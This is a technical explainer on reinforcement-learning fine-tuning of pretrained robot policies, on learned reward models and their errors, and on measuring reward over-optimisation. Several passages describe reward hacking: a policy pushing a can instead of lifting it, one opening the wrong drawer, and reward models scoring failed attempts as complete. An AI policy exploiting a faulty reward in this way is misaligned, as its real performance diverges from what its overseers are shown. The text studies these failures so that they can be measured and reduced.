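# Fine-tuning pretrained embodied agents on learned rewards, and the risk of over-optimisation

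## How embodied agents are pretrained and then trained on rewards

An embodied agent is a computer program that controls a physical robot or a simulated body. It takes in camera images and usually a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs motor commands. The rule that turns these inputs into commands is called the agent's policy, and today it is often a large neural network. Developers commonly train this network in two stages. First, it learns to predict the actions that people or planning programs took in recorded demonstrations. Then reinforcement learning adjusts it so that its own attempts earn a higher score, called the reward.

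The second stage depends on how accurately the score measures success. In a simulator, a few lines of code can check whether the carrot is on the plate. Elsewhere, developers may use a reward model, a second trained network that scores attempts in place of a human or a hand-written rule, but such a network makes mistakes. In reward over-optimisation, training keeps raising a faulty score while the robot gets no better at its task, gets worse, or develops a new fault that the score doesn't measure. How far this can go depends on how the two stages work.

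### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of what the cameras showed at each moment, what the instruction was, and what command the operator gave. Behaviour cloning treats such recordings as an ordinary prediction problem. Write $o$ for the observation (images and instruction, often the robot's joint angles, in some designs also earlier frames and actions), $a^\star$ for the demonstrated action, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ for the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to action $a$. Training then minimises

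$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,a^\star)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid o),$$

an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. A demonstrated action to which the network gave probability 0.9 costs about 0.1, and one to which it gave probability 0.01 costs 4.6, so the weights move towards making the recorded actions likely.

The result is a pretrained policy. A policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers usually build a VLA on a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it on demonstrations from many robots. Finally, they train it with the same kind of objective on a smaller set of demonstrations of the target task, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

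The objective does not measure whether the carrot reached the plate. A small error can carry the arm into a position that no demonstrator visited, where the next prediction is worse, and the errors compound. *Qwen-VLA* (2026), which describes a recent large VLA, justifies its reinforcement learning stage by noting that a policy can assign high likelihood to plausible actions and still fail once its own outputs have taken it away from the demonstrations.

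### Action tokens and action chunks

VLAs differ in how they produce actions, which matters a good deal for reinforcement learning. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model with seven billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations, that handles actions as if they were words. It divides the range of each of an action's seven dimensions, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, into 256 equal bins, and replaces the 256 least used entries in the language model's vocabulary with the bin numbers. The network outputs seven tokens per action, one after another, and training applies the likelihood objective only to those tokens. The probability of a whole action is the product of the seven token probabilities, so if each is 0.9, the action has probability 0.48.

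Other VLAs generate continuous actions, in chunks of several consecutive commands, by gradually removing noise. *π0* (2024) introduced a widely used model of this kind, which relies on flow matching. Training mixes a demonstrated chunk $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $\tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, for some $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The network takes this mixture as input and learns to predict the direction from noise to demonstration, $A - \epsilon$. For example, if the demonstrated movement is 2 cm and the noise is −1 cm, the mixture at $\tau = 0.5$ is 0.5 cm and the correct prediction is 3 cm. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and takes a few steps, each in the direction it predicts, to reach a usable chunk. Diffusion policies also start from noise and denoise it repeatedly, though along a different path. Both designs suit fast, dexterous work and can represent several distinct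 ways of doing a task, since different starting noise can lead to different movements.

The reinforcement learning method most often used on VLAs must know how likely an action was under the old weights and how likely it is under the new ones. For a token policy, this likelihood is the product of the token probabilities. A flow policy is trained with a squared error on directions and does not output a probability. Computing one requires integrating the whole flow and tracking how it stretches and squeezes the space of possible actions, which *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls infeasible for standard policy gradient methods. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *πRL* that the exact calculation is inaccurate when there are few denoising steps, and that the steps are deterministic, so reinforcement learning has no variation to explore.

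To get around this, they add randomness to the denoising. In the version called Flow-Noise, a small extra network adds Gaussian noise at every denoising step. Each step then has a known mean and spread, so its probability is easy to compute, and they use the probability of the entire denoising sequence in place of the missing probability of the final action. They discard the noise network after training. The other version, Flow-SDE, adds noise and corrects the predicted direction so that, in theory, the finished actions keep the same distribution. It adds noise at only one randomly chosen denoising step per chunk, which doubled training speed. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the success rate of π0 rose from 57.6% to 96.1% with Flow-SDE and 97.6% with Flow-Noise.

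Other methods avoid the problem but have their own drawbacks. Some optimise a lower bound on the likelihood. *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies with Density Transport* (2026) points out that this biases the gradient. Others estimate the ratio of new to old probability from changes in the flow-matching loss, without computing a density.

### One PPO update, and how GRPO differs

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Each update starts by running the current policy, with weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$, in many copies of the environment. This produces rollouts, each a complete attempt at a task with its observations and actions. The environment or a reward model then adds rewards.

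The next step is to assign credit to each action. A second predictor, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come from each state $s$, written $V(s)$. If the critic predicted 0.4 before the gripper closed and 0.7 afterwards, closing the gripper seems to have improved the expected reward by about 0.3. PPO implementations usually combine this one-step comparison with later ones, at shrinking weights, into a single number per action, the advantage $\hat{A}_t$. A positive advantage means things went better than the critic expected.

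Then the weights change so as to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\,\hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid o_t)}.$$

When $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and an action had probability 0.10 under the old policy, a positive advantage makes the objective rise until the probability reaches 0.12, after which it is flat. If the advantage is negative, the objective rises as the probability falls, but only down to 0.08. If the probability of an action with negative advantage has instead risen to 0.15, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the probability down. After one or more passes over the batch, the new policy becomes the old one and the cycle repeats with fresh rollouts. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that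 a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

PPO's clipping restrains each update relative to the policy just before it. The pretrained policy does not appear in the formula, so PPO on its own does not limit how far the policy moves from it over many updates. For example, an action whose probability starts at 0.01 and grows by a fifth with each update reaches 0.38 after twenty updates, even though every update stays within the clipping range.

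Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, comes from work on language models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed it in order to do without the critic, which is often as large as the policy. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares them with one another. In its simplest form, the advantage of attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

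and every step of the attempt gets the same value. If two rollouts in a group of eight succeed, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure, each action in the successful ones has advantage +1.73 and each action in the failures −0.58. The rest of the update keeps PPO's clipping. A clumsy movement in a successful rollout therefore gets as much credit as the decisive one, and a group in which every attempt fails teaches the policy nothing, because all the advantages are zero.

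Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, applied GRPO to a token-based variant of OpenVLA. They dealt with the second difficulty by sampling until every group included both successes and failures. After supervised fine-tuning on one demonstration per task, their policy succeeded on 17.3% of attempts at LIBERO's long tasks, and GRPO raised this to 91.7%. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, found that PPO outperformed every version of GRPO they tried on a simulated pick-and-place task. They suspect that GRPO's estimates become unstable when each action changes the scene for the next. They ran each comparison with only two random seeds, so the result is some reason to prefer PPO on robots, but not enough to rule out GRPO.

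### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Since many small updates can add up to a large change, developers want a measure of the total. The usual one is the KL divergence from a reference policy, a fixed policy that is normally the pretrained one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

Suppose a robot moves a can by either grasping or pushing it. The reference policy grasps with probability 0.9 and pushes with probability 0.1, and the fine-tuned policy does each with probability 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80, or about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be zero if the policies were identical, and ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, if the fine-tuned policy always pushed.

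KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. With the reference policy first, the example gives 0.37 nats instead of 0.51, and a policy that always pushed would have infinite divergence, because it would give zero probability to something the reference policy does. Authors use both orders, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. The expected divergence of a whole rollout is the sum of the expected divergences at its steps, so an average of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 0.8 nats over 80 steps. For flow policies, the probabilities in the formula are hard to compute, so a measured KL divergence depends on a substitute. A KL penalty, which discourages this divergence during training, has the same problem.

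### What reinforcement learning adds to imitation

Stanford's *RL for Robot Foundation Models*, a 2026 lecture, puts the practical case briefly: VLAs trained by imitation often level off at around 80% success, while robots that act on their own often need more than 99%. Liu and colleagues supply the most useful controlled comparison. They trained OpenVLA to put a named object on a plate in a simulator, with 16 objects and 16 table surfaces. One version learned from 16,000 demonstrations generated by a motion planner, a number beyond which more demonstrations no longer helped. The other started from a model warmed up on 140 demonstrations and then trained with PPO on the simulator's own reward, which was 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for placing it. The average success rates were these:

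| Test condition | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Unseen table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Unseen object | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| Two unseen objects, one of them named | 29.7% | 57.8% |
| Arm starts in a random pose | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object moves during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% |

PPO has the higher success rate in every row, but for different reasons. With an unseen table, both policies lose roughly a tenth or less of their success rate, so PPO already had most of that lead before the change. With an unfamiliar starting pose, the supervised policy loses more than half of its success rate, while the PPO policy loses 15%. The recorded attempts suggest that this is because the PPO policy had practised on its own mistakes and could recover from a missed grasp. The supervised policy carried on despite the error, or kept trying to grasp an object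 it was already holding.

The planner's demonstrations probably contained no such recoveries, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations might vary more. Their supervised baseline could also be improved. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment but stopped the supervised training early, on only 2,000 demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning then reached 82% in training conditions and an average of 62% outside them, against 92% and 77% for PPO. The gap outside training conditions was therefore 15 points, down from about 20 in the original experiment. It was only 2 points for visual changes (74% against 76%) but 36 points for changes of position and pose (46% against 82%), so PPO's advantage in physical execution looks solid.

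It is less clear whether reinforcement learning also helps on new tasks. Chen and colleagues saw no significant improvement on manipulation tasks absent from training, and concluded that reinforcement learning mainly refines actions. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that PPO changed the score of a standard version of π0.5, a successor to π0, by no more than four points on every test that swapped objects or changed the task. Evidently, a policy can become much better at moving without getting much better at following instructions. However, Li and colleagues did find gains on held-out LIBERO tasks, in one case from 43.3% to 71.8%.

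Reinforcement learning cannot replace earlier training on demonstrations, at least when the only reward is for success. When Li and colleagues skipped the task demonstrations, their model succeeded on 0% of attempts at five two-armed tasks, and reinforcement learning did not improve this because no rollout earned a reward. When the model was first trained on 1,000 demonstrations per task, reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 28.2% to 50.4%.

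### Checking success without a simulator

In all these training runs, a simulator stored the position of every object, so a program could check whether the can was beside the pot. The program used these positions both to compute the reward in training and to measure success in testing. The proxy reward (the score that training maximises) and the true outcome (what the designers want, measured independently of that score) were therefore nearly the same, and experiments of this kind can hardly reveal a gap between them.

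The policy may still earn the reward in a way nobody planned. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, every demonstration showed the robot grasping a can, lifting it and setting it down beside a pot. After reinforcement learning, the robot pushed the can there instead, which earned the same reward. This is harmless, even clever, if only the can's final position matters, but pushing an open, full can could spill it.

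In a real kitchen, there is no list of object positions, so a person or a program must judge from camera images whether the task is done. One response is to train in simulation and move the finished policy to a real robot. Li and colleagues did this on four tasks without any real demonstrations, and reinforcement learning more than doubled real-world success, from 17.5% to 38.5%, though most attempts still failed. Training on the real robot would avoid the mismatch between simulation and reality, but *FlowPRO* (2026) names the difficulty of designing real-world rewards as a bottleneck for such training.

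The PPO run of Poyarkov and colleagues took two million steps, or 25,000 rollouts of 80 steps each, for one simple task. At half a minute per rollout, a person would need over 200 hours to watch and score them all. A reward model can score them instead, provided it can distinguish images of the carrot on the plate from images of the carrot just in front of it.

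## What learned reward models measure and where they err

Most robot reward models start from a vision-language model (VLM), the same kind of web-trained network that underlies most VLAs, and take video frames and an instruction as input. Some are trained to predict whether the task is done, and others how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, or how much longer the robot will need, so a high score means something different for each type. What a model is trained to predict also partly determines whether it can distinguish a carrot on the plate from one just in front of it.

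### Success, progress, preference and value

A success classifier outputs a probability $p$ that the robot has done what the instruction asks. Developers fit it to examples marked as successes ($y=1$) or failures ($y=0$) by minimising $-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Some classifiers take the whole video, while the one trained in *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) takes only the current frame, sometimes with the first frame for comparison. A high score indicates that the goal condition holds, but not how the robot got there, so a robot that knocks over a cup on its way to the plate can still get the maximum score. A near miss also scores no higher than an arm that never moved. Hand-written checks of the final state also leave out how the robot got there. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods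 for scoring robot behaviour, notes that a rollout can satisfy such a check exactly and still fail the task.

A progress estimator outputs a number, often between 0 and 1, for how much of the task the robot has completed. People rarely label progress by hand. They usually take a successful video of $T$ frames and give frame $t$ the label $t/T$. A high score therefore means that the frame looks like one from late in a successful attempt. It doesn't measure how carefully the robot worked. Elapsed time is also a rough proxy for progress. If an operator spends half the video lining up the gripper, the label reaches 0.5 before the robot has touched anything.

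Such labels are hard to predict. Wu and colleagues took eleven evenly spaced frames from each video and labelled them from 0.0 to 1.0. Fine-tuning cut their estimator's average error from 0.38 to 0.30 and raised its exact accuracy from 13.1% to 13.9%. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven labels, a model that always output 0.5 would have an average error of 0.27. But unlike a constant, the estimator can still distinguish earlier frames from later ones, which may be enough to guide a policy.

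Preference models learn from comparisons. A person watches rollouts $A$ and $B$ and picks the better one, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns a score $r$ for each rollout into a probability of that choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Training minimises $-\log P$ of the choices people made between pairs of rollouts. $P$ depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the first rollout a 73% chance of being preferred, and so do scores of 102 and 101. A high score is therefore a prediction that people would prefer this rollout to lower-scoring ones. It doesn't show whether any of them succeeded, because people still pick one rollout when both fail.

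A value function, like the critic in PPO, predicts how the rest of an attempt will turn out. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, introduces RECAP, a training method built around a value function. A person marks each finished rollout as a success or a failure. The value function learns to predict the negative of the number of steps left until success, divided by the task's maximum length, which gives a value between −1 and 0. In a task of at most 1,000 steps, −0.2 means about 200 steps to go. The network assigns a probability to each of 201 bins, and the estimate is the probability-weighted average of the bin values.

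The change in this estimate shows which actions helped. Suppose it rises from −0.20 to −0.10 over 50 steps. The robot has come 100 steps closer to the goal in 50 steps, so the advantage is −0.05 + 0.10 = +0.05. The conference version of *π\*0.6* (2026) describes a laundry-folding episode in which the advantage turns negative when the arm swings up and crumples a folded shirt, although the robot recovers and finishes the job.

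RECAP uses these advantages to label actions. It adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input for actions above a task-specific threshold and "Advantage: negative" for the rest, then trains the policy to reproduce all the recorded actions given these labels. When given the positive label, the policy favours the better actions. This avoids PPO, which needs action probabilities that flow policies do not output. The robot then collects more rollouts, people mark them, and both networks train again. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and on some of the hardest tasks RECAP more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

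A high value in RECAP means that the policies and people in the training data usually finished the task soon from similar situations. It doesn't reflect anything the person marking the outcome ignored, and it can become outdated as the policy improves. The value function may also credit the wrong movement within a rollout, but a person still decides whether the rollout counts as a success. When a classifier or progress estimator supplies the reward, nobody makes that check. Wan and colleagues find throughout their survey that the easier a score is to obtain and the more often it is given, the less a high score reveals about the task.

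### RoboReward: failures made from successful videos

A reward model needs examples of failure to recognise it. Most robot datasets contain few, because their makers collected successful demonstrations for behaviour cloning. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) therefore turned successful demonstrations into examples of failure. It trained two models, with four and eight billion parameters, that take an instruction and a video of a whole rollout and output a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no relevant change, 2 means a small but insufficient change, 3 means good progress that violates a major requirement, 4 means the robot missed a single minor requirement, and 5 means it met them all.

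Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. Lee and colleagues took at most 1,200 from each of its component datasets and gave every original demonstration a 5 on the five-point scale. They added real failures from RoboArena, where people run policies on real robots and score each attempt from 0 to 100, and converted those scores to the same scale.

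Lee and colleagues then paired the successful videos with false instructions. A VLM described each video in detail, and a language model proposed other instructions that the video would satisfy only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove became a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot moved the pepper, and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short at several points, keeping the original instruction, so that the videos showed the task unfinished. Finally, a VLM discarded examples whose scores did not fit the rubric.

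The dataset has 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing, with different task descriptions in each part. One person checked each test example. Lee and colleagues ran 22 models on the test set and measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the correct score. The table shows eight of these models and also lists their results on the RoboArena rollouts separately.

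| Model | Rank | Error, all data | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 5 | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, the base of RoboReward 8B | 7 | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 22 | 1.607 | 1.443 |

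The newest general-purpose models in this comparison date from December 2025, so the results don't cover today's best. Specialised training clearly helped, as the eight-billion-parameter model improved on its base model by 0.227 points and beat much larger systems. GPT-5 mini's second place deserves some caution, because the same model checked the generated examples and the human annotators saw its reasoning as they worked. On the RoboArena rollouts, where people assigned the scores, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the untuned Qwen3-VL 8B.

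A comparison of training sets raises a similar doubt about the artificial failures. Training without them raised the smaller RoboReward model's error from 0.845 to 1.450 on the whole benchmark, and leaving out only the shortened videos raised it to 1.075. On RoboArena, however, the error was 0.806 with all the artificial failures and 0.797 without any. Lee and colleagues conclude that real failures from one type of robot are too narrow and that the artificial ones add variety. This is plausible, but most of the benchmark's failures outside RoboArena were made by the same relabelling and cutting as the artificial failures in the training set, so the comparison does not establish that artificial failures help a model recognise real ones on other robots.

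### Do better scores train better policies?

Before building the dataset, Lee and colleagues ran simulations to decide which kind of score to use. On three manipulation tasks from Robomimic, a standard benchmark, they trained VLMs to predict one of three scores from video: success or failure, continuous progress, or progress in five steps. Each model supplied the reward for fine-tuning a diffusion policy with DSRL, a method that keeps the policy's weights fixed and learns which starting noise leads to good actions. Both progress rewards worked nearly as well as the simulator's own success signal, but the learned success reward did much worse. Continuous and five-step progress performed about equally, so Lee and colleagues chose five steps, which people find easier to label consistently.

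These results favour progress scores, but in Robomimic the simulator computed the true progress of every attempt, including failed ones. Real videos usually come only with elapsed time, so a progress model for real robots is trained on poorer labels.

Lee and colleagues also took reward models from different stages of training, measured their error on held-out rollouts, and ran reinforcement learning to convergence with each one. Accuracy correlated strongly with the policy's final success rate ($r = 0.83$), which would account for about two thirds of the variation. It is therefore useful to test a reward model on recorded rollouts before an expensive training run. But the experiment covers only three simulated tasks, and recorded rollouts do not include new behaviour a policy may develop while training on the reward model's score.

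### Robometer: learning from comparisons

RoboReward manufactures failures because most real ones come without a score. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, found a way to use real failures without scoring them. Their model, Robometer, has four billion parameters. They trained it on more than a million videos from 21 types of robot, along with human and simulated demonstrations and failed rollouts. It minimises the sum of three losses:

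$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}.$$

The preference loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ applies to pairs of videos. The network outputs a probability $q$ that the first video fulfils the instruction better, and the loss is $-\log q$ if it does and $-\log(1-q)$ otherwise. This differs slightly from Bradley-Terry, since the network takes both videos as input together and does not score them separately. Every video in a pair has eight frames, so the network cannot use length to predict quality.

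The progress loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}$ uses the target $t/T$ for successful demonstrations. Robometer predicts a distribution over ten progress bins, and the loss is the cross-entropy between this distribution and the target. The success loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$ trains a classifier on each frame, with target 1 for the last frame of a demonstration and 0 for earlier ones, weighted to offset the much larger number of zeros. Because some operators keep recording after the task is done, Liang and colleagues inspected ten videos from each source to find where the task ended.

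Failed rollouts are hard to label for the progress loss. If the robot carries a marker to the pen holder and drops it, labels that rise to 1 are wrong, but so are zeros throughout, because the robot got most of the way. Someone would have to label the rise and fall in progress frame by frame. A comparison only requires knowing that the successful attempt is better than the failed one, however far the failed one got. Liang and colleagues therefore pair successful and failed attempts and train only on which is better. They also pair videos of different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction, and set the other's progress target to zero. Finally, they play part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work, and lower the progress targets to match.

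At run time, the reward usually comes from the progress output, but training on comparisons improves it because all three outputs share one network. Liang and colleagues measured this on 976 rollouts from laboratories outside the training data, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. Training on progress alone gave a τ of 0.31. Adding comparisons without failed rollouts raised it to 0.54, and adding the failed rollouts raised it to 0.64. If there were no ties, about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs would be ranked correctly. The average gap between the final scores of successes and failures grew from 0.08 to 0.32 on a scale of 0 to 1.

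The correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time on successful videos would not have shown any of this. It was 0.93 with progress training alone and 0.94 with everything added. Developers often report this correlation, but a model can score very well on it and still be poor at separating good attempts from bad ones. Robometer's training data explains only part of its lead over RoboReward. When trained on RoboReward's data, Robometer had a τ of 0.55, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for the two RoboReward models.

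### Typical errors

Reward models often score a task as complete too early. Lee and colleagues give an example from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data. A robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel, and the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5 even though the toy was apparently still hanging above the towel when the video ended. It also gave a 5 to a robot that had missed a drawer handle and left the drawer closed. When Lee and colleagues asked for a description of the second video, the model identified the objects correctly but filled in the usual course of events, in which the fingers closed around the handle and pulled. The model also made the opposite mistake, giving only 2 out of 5 to an attempt in which the drawer did open. Its description of that attempt stopped before the gripper reached the handle.

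Labels based on elapsed time probably make a reward model more likely to predict success too early. In a demonstration, the moment when the toy hovers over the towel comes near the end and might be labelled 0.9. The finished task looks only slightly different, and its label is only 0.1 higher.

A reward model can also err by accepting an attempt in which the robot may move perfectly but uses the wrong object. If every training video matches its instruction, the model can learn to predict the score without using the instruction. Adding false instructions is meant to prevent this. RoboReward's validation rules treat the wrong object as a major fault, but an otherwise good attempt can still correctly score 3, halfway up the scale. Robometer's target for a video of another task is zero. When Liang and colleagues used RoboReward on a real robot, they found that it often gave the maximum score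 to attempts with the wrong object.

Camera images sometimes lack the details needed to judge whether a robot is succeeding. The gripper may hide a handle, and no image shows how firmly the fingers hold a cup. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer may miss failures caused by contact forces or an unstable grasp until they become visible, and that using a small sample of frames limits its memory of past events. It is hard to judge the size of the visibility problem from RoboReward's benchmark, because the automatic check rejects generated examples in which the important details are not visible.

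A reward model's accuracy also depends on the robot and the camera. The larger RoboReward model had an average error of 0.10 on a dataset of single-arm pick-and-place tasks that contributed 2,384 training examples. Its error was 1.39 on a two-armed robot handling towels, with 161 examples, and 1.20 on a set of household tasks, with 167. The amount of training data doesn't fully explain these differences, because the error on another robot with only 293 examples was 0.45. General-purpose models vary by a similar amount. Gemini 3 Pro's error was 0.37 on the pick-and-place set and 1.49 on a set in which the robot moves objects without grasping them. A model's average error over many robots therefore doesn't reliably predict its error on a new one.

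Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, examined a wider problem, reward models' tendency to reward careless work. In one video, two robot arms lift a lid and knock it into a bowl that the instruction told them to avoid. All three reward models they tested gave the video high scores. On RoboArena rollouts, the models agreed with people about which of two attempts was better in 72% to 77% of pick-and-place comparisons, but in only 52% to 62% of comparisons involving tools (chance is 50%). Part of the disagreement may come from adding up a model's scores over all frames, which may favour long attempts.

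Tian, Wu and Bajcsy attribute reward models' errors to a shortage of recorded failures. They argue that poor visibility can't fully explain the errors, because people judge the same videos correctly without feeling any forces. Giving one model written descriptions of typical failures barely improved its rankings. Adding videos of failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding frame-by-frame scores for those videos raised it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. The descriptions came from evaluators' comments on the same tasks used in the test, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller.

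### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a failed rollout that the reward model scores as a success, and a false negative is a successful rollout that it scores as a failure. The two usually affect training differently, but the mean absolute error weights them equally. In a test of 50 failures and 50 successes, scoring ten failures as 5 instead of 1 adds 0.4 to the error, and so does scoring ten successes as 1 instead of 5.

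If errors were purely random, false positives and false negatives would weaken the average learning signal equally. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0, a share $\alpha$ of failures earns 1 by mistake, and a share $\beta$ of successes earns 0 by mistake. A success then earns $1-\beta$ on average and a failure earns $\alpha$, so the difference that training can exploit is $1-\alpha-\beta$. False positives still add more noise early in training, when failures are common. With 5 successes in 100 rollouts, a 10% false-positive rate produces 9.5 undeserved rewards on average, while a 10% false-negative rate removes only 0.5 deserved rewards.

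Real errors are seldom random. A reward model that mistakes a hovering toy for a placed one will probably do so again. Say the robot places the toy in 10 rollouts out of 100, holds it above the towel in 30 and drops it elsewhere in 60. If the model accepts every hovering toy, three quarters of the rewarded rollouts are failures, and the policy gets no extra reward for letting go. If the model instead accepts only genuine placements but rejects those made from the left, the policy can switch to the right and still do the task. That switch makes false negatives rarer, whereas rewarding false positives makes them more common. Lee and colleagues similarly describe false positives as reinforcing wrong behaviour and false negatives as weakening the signal, but their simulations did not vary the two errors separately.

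When successes are scarce, however, false negatives do more damage than a few random false positives, because GRPO needs at least one rewarded rollout in a group to learn anything. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, a group of eight has a 34% chance of containing at least one success. If the reward model misses half of the successes, the chance of a group with a rewarded success falls to 18%, and if it misses all of them, learning never starts. False negatives are also serious when the reward model consistently rejects the only method that works, for instance because the gripper has to block the camera's view at the end. The policy then learns to avoid the correct movement.

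## What reward over-optimisation is and how it is measured

Recorded rollouts, like those in RoboReward's benchmark, cannot show how a reward model will score the behaviour that training on its scores produces. Finding out whether the reward model's errors have done harm requires tracking both the proxy reward, here the reward model's average score, and the true outcome, such as the share of rollouts that end with the carrot on the plate, throughout training.

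### Two curves against distance

Reward over-optimisation is the part of a training run in which the proxy reward still rises while the true outcome stalls, falls or acquires a new fault. When both are plotted against the KL divergence from the pretrained policy, the proxy reward rises because training directly optimises it, and the true outcome usually rises too at first.

A policy can develop a new fault even as its success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy that came to open both the requested drawer and the wrong one more often. Anyone checking only for a drop in success would have missed the problem.

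A gap between the proxy reward and the success rate is not enough to show over-optimisation. If the proxy reward rises from 0.4 to 0.8 while the success rate rises from 40% to 60%, the proxy reward overstates the improvement, but the policy is still improving and further training may be worthwhile.

The horizontal axis shows distance rather than the number of updates because a run with a higher learning rate can reach much the same policy in fewer updates.

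### The experiment with a "gold" reward model

Plotting the true-outcome curve takes a large number of trustworthy judgements, because someone has to score the policy again at each distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided collecting these judgements from people by using a model as the judge. Most later measurements start from this experiment, which used only language models.

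Gao and colleagues took an existing reward model with six billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written prompts, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the labels for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned a language model with PPO, without a KL penalty, to raise a proxy's score, and recorded the gold score during training. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold score to a standard deviation of 1.

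They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. Its KL divergence from the original policy is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing among 1,000 answers corresponds to 5.9 nats.

With both methods, the gold score could rise, peak and then fall while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

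$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the early gain and $\beta$ controls how quickly it erodes. For PPO with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the slope of the curve, $\alpha - \beta - \beta \ln d$, reaches zero when $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1 = 1$, so the peak is at $d \approx 2.72$.

| $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
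|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

At 54.6 nats the gain has fallen to zero, and beyond that the policy is worse than before fine-tuning. The curve is fairly flat around its peak, so overshooting from 7.4 to 16 nats loses only a tenth of the gain. Under this formula the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the two coefficients are. Spread over an 80-step robot rollout, 7.4 nats would be about 0.09 nats per step, but the coefficients here are invented for illustration.

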